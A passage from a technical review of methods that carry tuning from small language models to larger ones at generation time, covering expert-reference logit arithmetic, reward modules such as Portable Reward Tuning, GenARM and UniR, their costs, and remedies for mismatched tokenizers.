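$$z_{\text{expert}} + (z_{\text{large untuned}} - z_{\text{small untuned}})$$

This form starts from the expert and uses the two untuned models to correct for size. Larger-scale general pre-training may no longer help once a model has specialised in a domain.

Their other results show that this can't be the whole explanation. The experts for trivia and GSM were also specialised, yet the larger base model improved on both. Scale also clearly helps with code when the large model is tuned directly, since it then scores 89.2. A later experiment rules out code as the obstacle. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) guided Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B expert trained to reason at length. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the expert alone scored 36.2, the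 32B model alone scored 48.3, and the two together scored 54.1.

A more likely explanation is how the expert was trained. Chat tuning and reasoning tuning mostly change how a model uses what it has already learned, whereas CodeLlama's long training on code also taught it new material. Where CodeLlama has learned which library function a program needs, both untuned models' predictions may be guesses, and the difference between them is a poor correction. The experiments don't isolate this cause, because Zhang and colleagues also used newer models and a target stronger than its expert.

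Liu and colleagues' attempt to update GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly stopped in September 2021, fits the same explanation. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B further on news articles, which raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about later events from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the difference to GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This improvement is statistically significant but only about a quarter of Llama-2-7B's.

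The test was also easy in some respects. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only five tokens and could not continue a half-written answer, so guidance could change only the choice between the letters A, B, C and D. The articles came from a search for each test question, so the expert was trained on much more relevant text than a general news update would contain.

### Which tokens change

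Liu and colleagues examined the effect of chat tuning on individual tokens. In GSM solutions, they measured how much guidance raised the probability of the token that the guided 13B model favoured. The average rise was 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where it gives the result. In TruthfulQA answers, the words that gained most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". Liu and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly affects reasoning and style.

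The comparison between the two sides of the equation is weaker evidence than it looks. After "16 − 3 =", the untuned model may already give 13 a probability close to 1, which leaves little room for tuning to raise it. A small change there therefore doesn't show that tuning adds no knowledge.

Guidance changed the most likely token at 13.5% of positions on GSM and 24.6% on ToxiGen, most often near the start of the answer. Reinforcement learning for mathematics appears to change it at even fewer positions. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took 50 solutions written by a 32B model after such training and fed them token by token to its untuned version. The untuned model's first choice matched the next token 95.2% of the time. Many of the mismatches came where the trained model checked its work, went back or tried another approach.

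A few early tokens can greatly affect how well a model reasons. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) swaps openings between the untuned Olmo-3-7B and a version trained by reinforcement learning. On its own, the untuned model solved 41.7% of the problems and the trained one 75.1%. The untuned model solved 77.7% when it continued an opening by the trained one, while the trained model solved only 43.7% when it continued an opening by the untuned one. In 99% of the trained model's solutions, "Okay" followed the first blank line, and forcing this cue on the untuned model also raised its score to 77.7%. If training mostly teaches a model when to start reasoning in a way it already can, the difference between the tuned and untuned versions of a small model may be enough to set off the same behaviour in a larger one. But then a one-word prompt might work as well as a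 preference module, and it would need almost no resources.

### Carrying over reasoning

Ouyang and colleagues took their experts from SimpleRL-Zoo, a collection of models tuned only by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as its reference. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Both groups used $\alpha = 1$.

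| Study | Expert | Target | Test | Target alone | Expert alone | Guided | Target tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | SimpleRL-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | SimpleRL-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 | 68.6 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 81.3 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | SimpleRL-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |
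| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |

In every row, the guided model beats both the target and the expert. With the 14B expert, Ouyang and colleagues closed an average of 84.8% of the gap over six mathematics tests. As with Llama 2, much of this gain is due to the expert, which would close about 65% of the gap on its own. The guided 32B model beat the expert by an average of 2.7 points.

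Zhang and colleagues closed less of the gap, about 30% across six tests. Their expert was far smaller, and they compared against a directly tuned model trained on 800,000 examples. The same guided model closed 45% of the gap to a 32B model tuned on only 1,000 examples.

Larger experts did better in both studies. In Ouyang and colleagues' MATH500 tests, a 1.5B expert closed 40% of the 32B model's gap, a 7B expert closed 82% and a 14B expert closed 95%. The 1.5B result is probably too low, because the prompt didn't match the one used in that expert's training. Zhang and colleagues raised their AIME 2024 score from 22.5 to 35.8 by replacing the 1.5B expert with a 7B one. They don't give the 7B expert's own score beside it, so the comparison doesn't show whether using that expert alone would work better.

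The two AIME rows also show how much the starting score depends on the set-up. Testing the untuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same competition, Ouyang and colleagues got 3.3 and Zhang and colleagues got 14.6. Ouyang and colleagues ran the untuned model once per problem, always choosing the most likely token, but averaged 32 random samples for the guided one. Zhang and colleagues averaged eight samples for each. If the starting score were 14.6, the share of the AIME gap closed by Ouyang and colleagues would fall from 62% to 28%. A gap measured from a single attempt at 30 problems is very uncertain, though 28% isn't a proper correction because other settings differed too.

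An expert can improve a target that already performs much better than it does. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which scored 30.0 on AIME 2024, raised the directly tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 45.8 to 47.5 on that test and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025. Each test has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to half a problem and just under one problem, which is weak evidence by itself. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the same method to large models that read images, with small visual reasoning models as experts, and reports gains on spatial and mathematical questions.

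### How strong should the guidance be?

A strength of 1 has been a reasonable default for general tuning and for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues got their best results at 1 and used it for every pair of models. Ouyang and colleagues also used 1 in their main experiments, although 0.5 scored best when they varied the strength on MATH500. Accuracy stayed fairly high between 0.3 and 1.5.

A higher strength makes sense when a developer cares about one property more than the rest. *DExperts* used 2.0 to reduce toxicity and 3.2 to make text sound positive or negative, which made the text somewhat less fluent. On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues varied the strength from 0.2 to 2.0. Truthfulness kept rising, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger guidance made the model decline more questions.

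No single strength $\alpha$ can correct a difference that points the wrong way. Suppose tuning the large model directly would raise the logit of "check" by 2 and lower that of "so" by 1. If the small pair's difference is +1 and −0.5, doubling it gives exactly the right result. If the difference is +1 and +1, no value of $\alpha$ does. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), which uses the same rule to suppress knowledge that a model should not have, states more generally that recovery is exact only if the difference between the large models is linear in the logits. For other cases it tests a cruder rule, which bans the $k$ tokens that the small unwanted model favours most over the small wanted one.

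The right strength may also change within an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a geometry problem where the guided model lacked the key idea and kept rewriting the same equations for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing. They suggest lowering $\alpha$ when the text starts to repeat, but did not test this. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) adjusts the weights of several small experts while generating. Its transfers from 7B to 13B models closed 96.4% of the gap to full tuning when each expert handled a single task, and 86.3% when several tasks were combined.

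### A new size or a new family?

Most of this evidence is about transfer between models of different sizes. Ouyang and colleagues describe their method as effective across model families, but they took the difference for each Qwen target from another Qwen model and the difference for Llama-3.1-70B from Llama-3.1-8B. Their Llama result, a rise from 56.1 to 82.2 on school word problems, therefore shows that the method works within a second family, but not that a module can move from one family to another.

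| Study | Source of the difference | Target | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DExperts* | GPT-2 | GPT-3 Ada | Generation, same developer |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon | Other sizes in each family | Size |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B and 70B | Size |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | Family, for one-letter answers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | Larger models in each family | Size |
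| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-32B | Size, and a general target instead of a mathematical one |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.3-70B, OLMo-2-32B and EXAONE-3.5-32B | Family |

The last row is the most direct test of portability. Zhang and colleagues matched the vocabularies by pairing tokens with similar spellings, then used their 1.5B Qwen expert to guide three models from other developers. All three improved on MATH500, and EXAONE-3.5-32B gained 25.9 points. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), the difference between tuned and untuned versions of OLMo2-1B improved Llama-3.1-8B, and the guided model also beat the small expert.

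These results show that a difference can carry over to a different model family, but not how much of its effect is lost, because neither study compares a module from the target's own family with one from another family on the same target. We can't infer the loss from EXAONE's large gain, which may reflect a low starting score.

A developer can also retrain the module for its new target. Zhang and colleagues collected mathematics problems that either the expert or the target had solved, but not both, and trained the expert to prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one. This taught the expert to correct the target's mistakes and leave the target's correct answers alone. With 10,000 of these solution pairs, the guided model's score on the hardest MATH500 problems rose from 55.3 to 58.5, but its programming score fell from 54.1 to 52.4. The module had been retrained only on mathematics,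 and it had also become specific to one target.

### The cost of running three models

The target, the expert and the reference must all run for every generated token, and all three have to fit in memory. How much this matters depends on their relative sizes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, guiding a 13B target with a pair of 7B models took about 2.4 times as long as running a tuned 13B model. With a 70B target, it took about 1.5 times as long as running a tuned 70B model, and a 512-token answer took 88 seconds instead of 56. Zhang and colleagues' pair of 1.5B models slowed a 32B target from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second and still fitted on the same two graphics processors. The 14B pair that worked best for Ouyang and colleagues needs much more computation and memory, because it nearly doubles the number of parameters in use, from 32 to 60 billion.

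Liu and colleagues ran the three models one after another, as did Zhang and colleagues. Running them at the same time on separate processors removes most of the delay. A trial version by Liu and colleagues was about as fast as a directly tuned model, but it used three processors instead of one.

Mitchell and colleagues saved time in another way, by having the small expert draft several tokens ahead. The two untuned models process the whole draft in one pass, and the software keeps it up to the first token that differs from what the guided model would produce. The output is the same as with ordinary generation. Because most of the small expert's tokens match the guided model's, the speed of a guided Llama-2-70B rose from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second on one set of questions. The tuned 70B model generated 9.3 tokens a second without drafting.

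Access to the target can limit the method more than speed does. The rule needs the target's scores for the whole vocabulary at every position, but a commercial interface may return only a handful, as OpenAI's did for GPT-3.5. Developers who control the target's weights can avoid the extra computation during generation by using the same difference as a training signal, as Feng and colleagues do. Those who can't or don't want to train the target can run two models instead of three by using a directly trained reward, as Chijiwa and colleagues do.

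## Can a single guidance model be trained for reuse?

Guiding a base model with the difference between an expert and a reference is wasteful, because both must run at every token. The difference is also a by-product, since the developer trained the expert to write well on its own, not to guide another model. A developer who expects to change base models can instead train one network to represent the difference directly, by assigning a reward to every possible next token. So far this has reduced the compute needed for transfer, with little evidence of better results.

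### Portable Reward Tuning

The most direct version of the idea is Portable Reward Tuning, in which Chijiwa and colleagues keep the examples and the loss of ordinary tuning and change only which weights learn. Training on one position of a text works as follows:

1. The frozen source model computes a log-probability for every possible next token.
2. The reward network reads the same text and outputs one number per token, which the software adds to the source's log-probabilities.
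3. The softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually comes next.
4. The update changes the weights of the reward network only.

To guide another model, the software computes the target's log-probabilities, adds the rewards, applies the softmax function and draws a token. With $r_\theta$ for the reward network's outputs, the two distributions are

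$$P_{\text{training}} = \text{softmax}\big(\log \pi_{\text{source}} + r_\theta\big), \qquad P_{\text{use}} = \text{softmax}\big(\log \pi_{\text{target}} + r_\theta\big)$$

There is no strength factor to choose in training, because the network can learn the scale of its own rewards.

In the experiments, the reward network starts as a copy of the source model, so its first outputs are the source's own logits. In the earlier example, the source gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding the two sets of logits squares and renormalizes these probabilities, so training starts from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If the text continues with B, the update raises B's reward and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so A's falls about six times as much as C's. The updates become small once the combination predicts B confidently, so the reward network learns mainly what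 the source does not already predict well.

The loss can also be interpreted as reward learning. The log-probability of the correct token is a lower bound on the gap between that token's reward and the average reward of the tokens the source would have written, so raising the log-probability raises the bound. Bradley-Terry training widens a similar gap between preferred and rejected answers. Here the source's own predictions replace the rejected answers, so the developer needs only good examples.

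Every tuned model has an implicit reward that reproduces it, so a perfectly trained reward network and a perfectly trained expert would transfer the same information. The reward network can transfer better only if its imperfections do less harm on a new model than the expert's do.

### Results on larger and newer models

For the language experiments, Chijiwa and colleagues trained on Tulu v2, a large collection of instructions with good responses. They tested the guided models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that Liu and colleagues also used, and on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions. Some transfers went from a small Llama, Qwen or Falcon model to larger ones in the same series. Others went from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, which is closer to what a team faces when a new generation of models comes out.

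The reward networks reached accuracy comparable to emulated fine-tuning, the expert-reference method of Mitchell and colleagues, and the guided models benefited from the better target models. The same was true of image classifiers, including when the target was trained on more images than the source. The comparison is well controlled because both methods used the same data and differed only in whether the reward was explicit.

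In one example, Llama-3-8B without guidance answered a word problem with only "18", which was wrong. With a reward network trained on Llama-3.2-1B, it worked through the problem in steps and reached the correct answer, 21. As with chat tuning, the gain may come from better use of knowledge the target model already had.

Transfer failed for code with Falcon3. With the reward network, the 7B and 10B targets scored lower than the untuned models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, although reward networks helped Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Chijiwa and colleagues trace the failure to the 1B source model, which had barely improved at code during training. The network had learned nothing useful about code, so its rewards acted as noise. A developer could catch this before transfer by checking whether the reward network improves the source model.

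The target must also share the source's vocabulary. Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 meets this condition, but the upgrade from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 would not.

### What one model fewer saves

Replacing two equally large models with one should roughly halve the extra time per token. The measured savings were less regular.

| Transfer | Target alone | With expert and reference | With reward network |
|---|---|---|---|
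| Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B | 26.0 ms | 39.8 ms | 27.8 ms |
| Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-8B | 17.1 ms | 24.4 ms | 22.7 ms |

The reward network removed 87% of the extra time with Llama 2 and 23% with Llama 3, where the saving of 1.7 milliseconds is no larger than the spread in the measurements. The software's scheduling of the models evidently matters as much as their number.

Memory use follows the expected pattern more closely. In Chijiwa and colleagues' tests on image models, a directly tuned ViT-L-14, a large image classifier, needed 2.96 GB. Guiding a ViT-L-14 with an expert and a reference, both of the smaller ViT-B-16 type, took 3.79 GB. Guiding it with one reward network took 3.38 GB, which is about half the extra memory.

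Training becomes somewhat slower because the frozen source also has to process every example. For ViT-B-16, each batch took 151 milliseconds instead of 116. Memory use rose by only 2%, since training doesn't need to compute updates for the source. The developer does this extra work only once, and every token generated afterwards takes less computation.

### The entropy regulariser

The closeness bound described earlier compares a single target with the source. Chijiwa and colleagues also consider a population of possible base models, using a PAC-Bayesian bound. This type of bound limits the average error of a population of models on new data. Adding a reward network to each base model produces a population of guided models. The bound on their error grows with the KL divergence between the guided and base populations. This divergence is zero if the network gives every token the same reward.

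This suggests keeping the rewards as even as the task allows. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, so Chijiwa and colleagues apply the softmax function to the rewards alone and subtract the entropy of the result from the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P_{\text{training}}(y^*) - \alpha\, H\big(\text{softmax}(r_\theta)\big)$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct token, $H$ is the entropy and $\alpha$ is the weight on the entropy. For three tokens, a reward distribution of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39, and one of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an entropy of 1.09. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the network towards a more even distribution, which gives the base model more influence over which token is chosen.

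The theory is only a loose motivation, because its bound depends on the divergence between the two populations, which nobody can compute. The bound also includes the guided models' average error on the training data across all possible targets, which a developer who trains with one source never measures.

In the experiments, raising $\alpha$ made the reward network less accurate when used alone. The guided models performed no worse, and some improved, possibly because the penalty removes biases that the network inherited from the source model and that the target model doesn't need. A network's standalone accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its value as a module.

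Chijiwa and colleagues do not yet consider the regulariser practical, because the best $\alpha$ depends on both the task and the pretrained model. A developer would have to try several values on each new target, which requires test data for the task and offsets part of the saving from reuse.

### Training on preference pairs

Portable Reward Tuning needs good answers to imitate. Xu and colleagues instead train GenARM on preference pairs, while *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) and *Universal Reasoner* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2025) use reinforcement learning. In these three alternatives, the module is a small language model, and the software multiplies its next-token probabilities by the target model's.

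| Method | Training signal | Module | Base model in training | Larger target | Result on the larger target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM (Xu and colleagues) | Preference pairs | Tulu2-7B | None | Tulu2-70B | Over 70% of the gap to direct tuning closed |
| IPA (Lu and colleagues) | Score from a toxicity classifier | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Toxicity down from 0.275 to 0.150 |
| UniR (Kim and colleagues) | Correct final answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics average up from 51.1 to 53.6 |
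| UniR (Kim and colleagues) | Correct final answers | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics average up from 33.7 to 35.5 |

GenARM defines the reward of an answer as the sum of the log-probabilities that the module, $\pi_r$, gives to its tokens. The Bradley-Terry loss then makes this sum higher for the preferred answer $y^w$ than for the rejected answer $y^l$:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y^w_t) - \beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y^l_t)\Big)$$

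The constant $\beta_r$ scales the rewards, and each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation has the same form but divides each probability by the one a fixed base model gives the same token. GenARM omits this division, and Xu and colleagues argue that this lets the module work with any base model.

GenARM's module starts as a copy of one language model, and without a reference model's probabilities to divide by, that model's own tendencies remain in the rewards. Guiding with GenARM therefore partly means averaging two language models. Xu and colleagues prove that the log-probability form can express any reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, but their proof concerns whole answers and does not show how well a trained module works with a new model.

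Still, the transfers worked well within the Tulu2 family. Xu and colleagues trained the 7B module on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and tested it on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares two answers. Judged against Tulu2-7B's answers, the guided 7B model scored higher than a directly tuned one, the guided 13B model nearly matched its tuned counterpart, and the guided 70B model closed over 70% of the gap. Judged against GPT-4's answers, the guided 70B model closed about 50% of the gap, or over 60% after a correction for answer length.

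How GenARM compares with best-of-N sampling also depends on the opponent. With an ordinary 7B reward model choosing among sixteen answers, best-of-N lost to GenARM head-to-head at every size. When each method was compared with GPT-4 and the results were corrected for length, best-of-N scored higher than both GenARM and the directly tuned 70B model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its shorter answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also found best-of-N ahead of token-level guidance, though it used scorers for unfinished text rather than GenARM. GenARM needs much less computation even where its quality is lower, because the large model writes one answer instead of sixteen.

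A developer can also combine several modules. Xu and colleagues trained one 7B module for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and used both to guide Alpaca-65B. Changing the weight given to each module shifted the balance between the two goals without retraining. They lacked the resources to tune the 65B model directly for comparison. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend the method by handling several preferences in a single module.

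*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loss to models that read images. Its 1.5B module took 0.4 hours to train and raised LLaVA-1.5's scores by 6.7% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. However, the target model writes both answers in each training pair, so the module learns from the target's answers before guiding it. The gain is therefore weak evidence that a finished module can guide a model whose answers it hasn't learned from.

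### Training by reinforcement

In Inference-Time Policy Adapters, the base model and the module generate text together, a classifier scores it, and reinforcement learning updates only the module. GPT-3 was too expensive to run throughout training, so Lu and colleagues used a cheaper model instead. This substitution provides a rare direct test of how much performance a module loses when it is trained with a different base model from the one it will guide.

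The task was to continue prompts without toxic language. Lu and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt, recorded the toxicity of the worst one and averaged the results across prompts. GPT-3 alone scored 0.275. A module trained with ordinary GPT-2 as a stand-in for GPT-3 lowered this to 0.150, and one trained with a GPT-2 XL that had learned to imitate GPT-3's outputs lowered it to 0.101. The first module thus achieved 72% of the second module's improvement without any training specific to GPT-3, and the rest came from using a stand-in that matched GPT-3 more closely.

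Ordinary GPT-2 could not serve as the stand-in for a harder task, writing a sentence that contains given keywords in a given order. GPT-2 couldn't do this, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no successes to reward. With the imitation of GPT-3 as the stand-in, the module raised GPT-3's success rate from 37.0% to 88.5%, compared with 72.9% for a GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written examples. Collecting the outputs to imitate cost $28.59, while fine-tuning GPT-3 cost $156.82. Apparently, a module can be trained with a weaker base model only if that model can already do the task some of the time.

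Universal Reasoner, or UniR, uses the same arrangement for mathematics. The frozen base model and the module write eight solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then changes only the module's weights to make solutions that score above the group's average more likely.

Most of the gain disappeared when Kim and colleagues moved the modules to larger models. When the models always chose the most likely token, the Qwen module raised the average of its own 3B base model from 35.6 to 43.9, a gain of 8.3 points, but added only 2.5 points to the 14B model. The Llama module added 9.9 points to its 3B base model and 1.8 to the 8B one. The 8B model scored only 33.7 without the module, so lack of room for improvement can't explain its small gain. With the module, it reached 35.5, slightly below the 36.0 of the guided 3B model, so upgrading to the larger model while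 keeping the old module brought no improvement.

Kim and colleagues' theory may explain this loss. They prove that an ideally trained module would learn a kind of value function. The function's correct values depend on which model writes the rest of the text. The experiments left out the KL penalty that the theorem assumes, so the trained modules may not match this ideal, but they still learned from solutions that the source model helped write.

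Modules transferred more easily between similar models. A 0.5B module trained on written problems improved Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a related model that reads images, on two sets of visual mathematics problems. But a module from another family, Llama, lowered Qwen2.5-3B's average from 35.6 to 18.3. An untrained Llama module lowered it to 12.7, so the training carried over something useful, but not enough to offset the harm from an imperfect translation between the two vocabularies.

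### Better transfer or only cheaper transfer?

The clearest evidence comes from Chijiwa and colleagues' comparison with emulated fine-tuning. The explicit reward matched the implicit one, and its only clear advantage was that it required less compute.

Two other comparisons seem to favour purpose-built modules, but neither is a clean test of reuse. On Qwen2.5-3B, UniR averaged 42.7 when sampling, and the expert-reference method of Ouyang and colleagues averaged 36.3 with models of the same size. Kim and colleagues had trained the UniR module together with this 3B model, whereas the expert was trained alone, so the result shows the benefit of training a module for its target, which is almost the opposite of reuse. On GPT-3, the module that Lu and colleagues trained with GPT-2 reached a toxicity of 0.150, compared with 0.223 for a *DExperts* pair. This is a fairer test of transfer because both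 came from GPT-2, but the module was trained against the same toxicity classifier that scored the test, while the pair was trained on labelled comments.

Another of Kim and colleagues' experiments suggests that special training may be unnecessary. They added the logits of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small reasoning model that Zhang and colleagues also used as their expert, to those of Qwen2.5-3B without subtracting a reference. The average score rose from 35.6 to 43.7, almost the same as with the purpose-trained UniR module, though the reasoning model alone scored only 32.8. Training the reasoning model further together with the 3B model raised the average to 46.9. A team that already has a good small model could therefore try it as a guide before training anything.

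Running one extra model still slows generation. UniR increased a Llama model's time per token from 26 to 41 milliseconds, although a drafting technique similar to Mitchell and colleagues' reduced it to 28.

None of the four main methods trains a module with more than one base model. Portable Reward Tuning and UniR each use one, IPA uses a single stand-in for the base model, and GenARM uses none. Rotating the base model during training would penalise rewards that help only one model. It would also measure the average error across models, which appears in Chijiwa and colleagues' bound.

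## What happens when the two models use different tokenizers?

In nearly all the transfers described so far, the two models shared a vocabulary, usually because they came from the same family. Switching to another developer's model usually means switching tokenizers. The tokenizer can also change between generations from the same developer, as it did from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5.

The effect of a tokenizer mismatch depends on what the preference module reads and returns. If the module is a reward model that scores finished answers, the software can convert the target model's tokens back into text and split that text again with the reward model's own tokenizer. If the module adjusts next-token scores, the software can add those adjustments to the target's logits only if each token ID stands for the same piece of text in both vocabularies.

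Even a whole-answer reward can be awkward to use across tokenizers, because some reinforcement learning code passes the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model. For this reason, the training experiments in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer.

### One text, one valid split

Two tokenizers also split the same text in different places, so renumbering the vocabulary would not solve the problem. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces in a fixed order. Many token sequences can spell the same text, but the tokenizer produces only one, and the model trains on that one.

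*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* shows the consequence with the prompt "Hello wor", which the tokenizer of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, splits into "Hello" and " wor". The model then gives the natural continuation, "ld", a probability of only about 0.0005, whereas after "Hello" alone it gives " world" a probability of 0.03. The three correct letters make the right word about 60 times less likely because " world" was always a single token in training, so "ld" never followed " wor". Picking the most likely token twice produces "Hello worl,".

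When the target model's text stops partway through one of the preference module's tokens, the module must score continuations of a token sequence that never appeared in its training data. The resulting errors can be large. On English text cut at random characters, OLMo2-1B needed 6.94 bits to encode each next character, compared with 0.85 bits per character when the cut fell between tokens.

Researchers have tried four main remedies.

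| Remedy | What the models have to share | What it loses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping vocabulary entries | Tokens with matching spellings | Tokens without a good match | Almost none |
| Aligning spans | A finished text that both can score | The score of each token within a span | One pass over the text by the scoring model |
| Searching over chunks | Only strings | Any continuation that the target does not sample | Many sampled chunks, all scored |
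| Predicting bytes | The 256 possible byte values | Very little accuracy, but some tokenizers do not work | About five times slower generation |

### Mapping vocabulary entries

The remedy that takes the least computation is to pair each token in one vocabulary with a token in the other. Chen and colleagues do this during generation, using a 1.5B module to guide models that read images. At each position, they take the module's most likely tokens, convert each to text, encode that text with the target's tokenizer and transfer the probability. They report gains on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and DeepSeek-VL2, two models from other families.

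A token in the module's vocabulary may have no counterpart in the target model's. For example, if the module has "unhappi" and the target has only "un" and "happi", the probability of "unhappi" can't be transferred directly. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to the longest target token that begins the same way, here "un", and adds up the probabilities assigned to each target token. If "bell" is the longest match for two tokens with probabilities of 0.17 and 0.09, it receives 0.26. The probability of tokens with no match goes into a separate category. The mapping depends only on the two vocabularies, so a developer computes it once.

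An older method ignores spelling and matches the two models' probabilities by rank, from highest to lowest. If one model gives "Paris" 70% and the other gives "London" 70%, the method counts no difference between them. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Qwen3.5-2B on the next-token probabilities of larger models. With Qwen3-32B as the larger model, rank matching raised the average score on six mathematics and programming tests from 24.7 to 25.1, while the longest-prefix rule raised it to 39.0. With two other larger models, rank matching reached 34.2 and 32.8, and the prefix rule reached 41.5 and 38.7.

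A bad mapping between tokenizers can outweigh the benefit of the module. Kim and colleagues' Llama module cut the average score of Qwen2.5-3B roughly in half, while Zhang and colleagues' Qwen expert improved three models from other families with a mapping based on similar spellings. One plausible reason is that Zhang and colleagues subtracted a reference from the expert, which cancels many mapping errors because they affect both alike. Kim and colleagues' module has no reference to subtract, so a token that the mapping misses can end up with a probability near zero even if it is a good choice.

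### Aligning spans of finished text

Both tokenizers can split an existing text, and each model can score every span between the tokenizers' shared boundaries in full. This makes alignment useful for training, but not for choosing the target model's next token.

Most of the evidence comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model computes the probability of each token in it. Training then raises the probability of the tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. The teacher is usually a complete model rather than a preference module, but a module that supplies token rewards to a model with a different vocabulary needs the same alignment between the two sets of tokens.

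*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) finds the spans with two pointers, one for each token sequence. Whichever pointer has covered less text moves forward, and the span ends when both have covered the same amount. *SimCT* (2026) similarly defines its units as the smallest spans that do not split a token of either model.

Within a span, each model's log-probabilities add up to its score for that text. The teacher's total then has to be divided among the student's tokens, and there are several ways to do it. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) divides each teacher token's log-probability among the student tokens it overlaps, in proportion to the number of characters they share. In an example adapted from the paper, the student splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the teacher splits it into "unhappi"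 and "ness", with log-probabilities of −2.1 and −0.1. Two of the seven letters in "unhappi" belong to "un", so "un" receives two-sevenths of −2.1, which is −0.6. The remaining −1.5 and the −0.1 for "ness" go to "happiness".

Niu and colleagues instead keep the proportions of the student's own log-probabilities:

$$\log q_i = \frac{L_T}{L_S}\,\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the student's probability for its token $i$, $q_i$ is the target value for that token, and $L_T$ and $L_S$ are the teacher's and the student's total log-probabilities for the span. If the student's log-probabilities are −0.5 and −0.6 and the ratio of the totals is 2, both double, to −1.0 and −1.2.

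| Log-probability | "un" | "happiness" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Teacher's, divided by letters | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| Teacher's, in proportion to the student's | −1.0 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

Both rules preserve the total, but they train the student differently. Dividing by letters puts nearly all the blame on "happiness", while the proportional rule spreads it almost evenly. The teacher never scored "un" by itself, so its output can't show which split is right. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the teacher's score only where both models have a token covering exactly the same text. In this example, it would skip the whole word. *CAST* (2026) uses coarser units, assigning credit to chunks of six aligned tokens.

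Niu and colleagues tested their method with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and a tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the student. The student's average score on six reasoning tests rose from 35.1 to 40.7, while two earlier methods for crossing tokenizers reached 35.7 and 35.9. But the earlier methods did not train on the student's own answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from better alignment.

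A developer who needs only one score per answer can skip token alignment. Gorbett and Shirazi use the likelihood of an answer under a model from another family as a reward. For a whole answer, they can average the log-probabilities of the scoring model's own tokens. Every token in the answer then receives the same reward, so the finer signal that alignment was meant to preserve is lost. Their experiments used the token-level version. In comparisons by two automatic judges, the trained models beat their starting versions 52.5% to 71.4% of the time.

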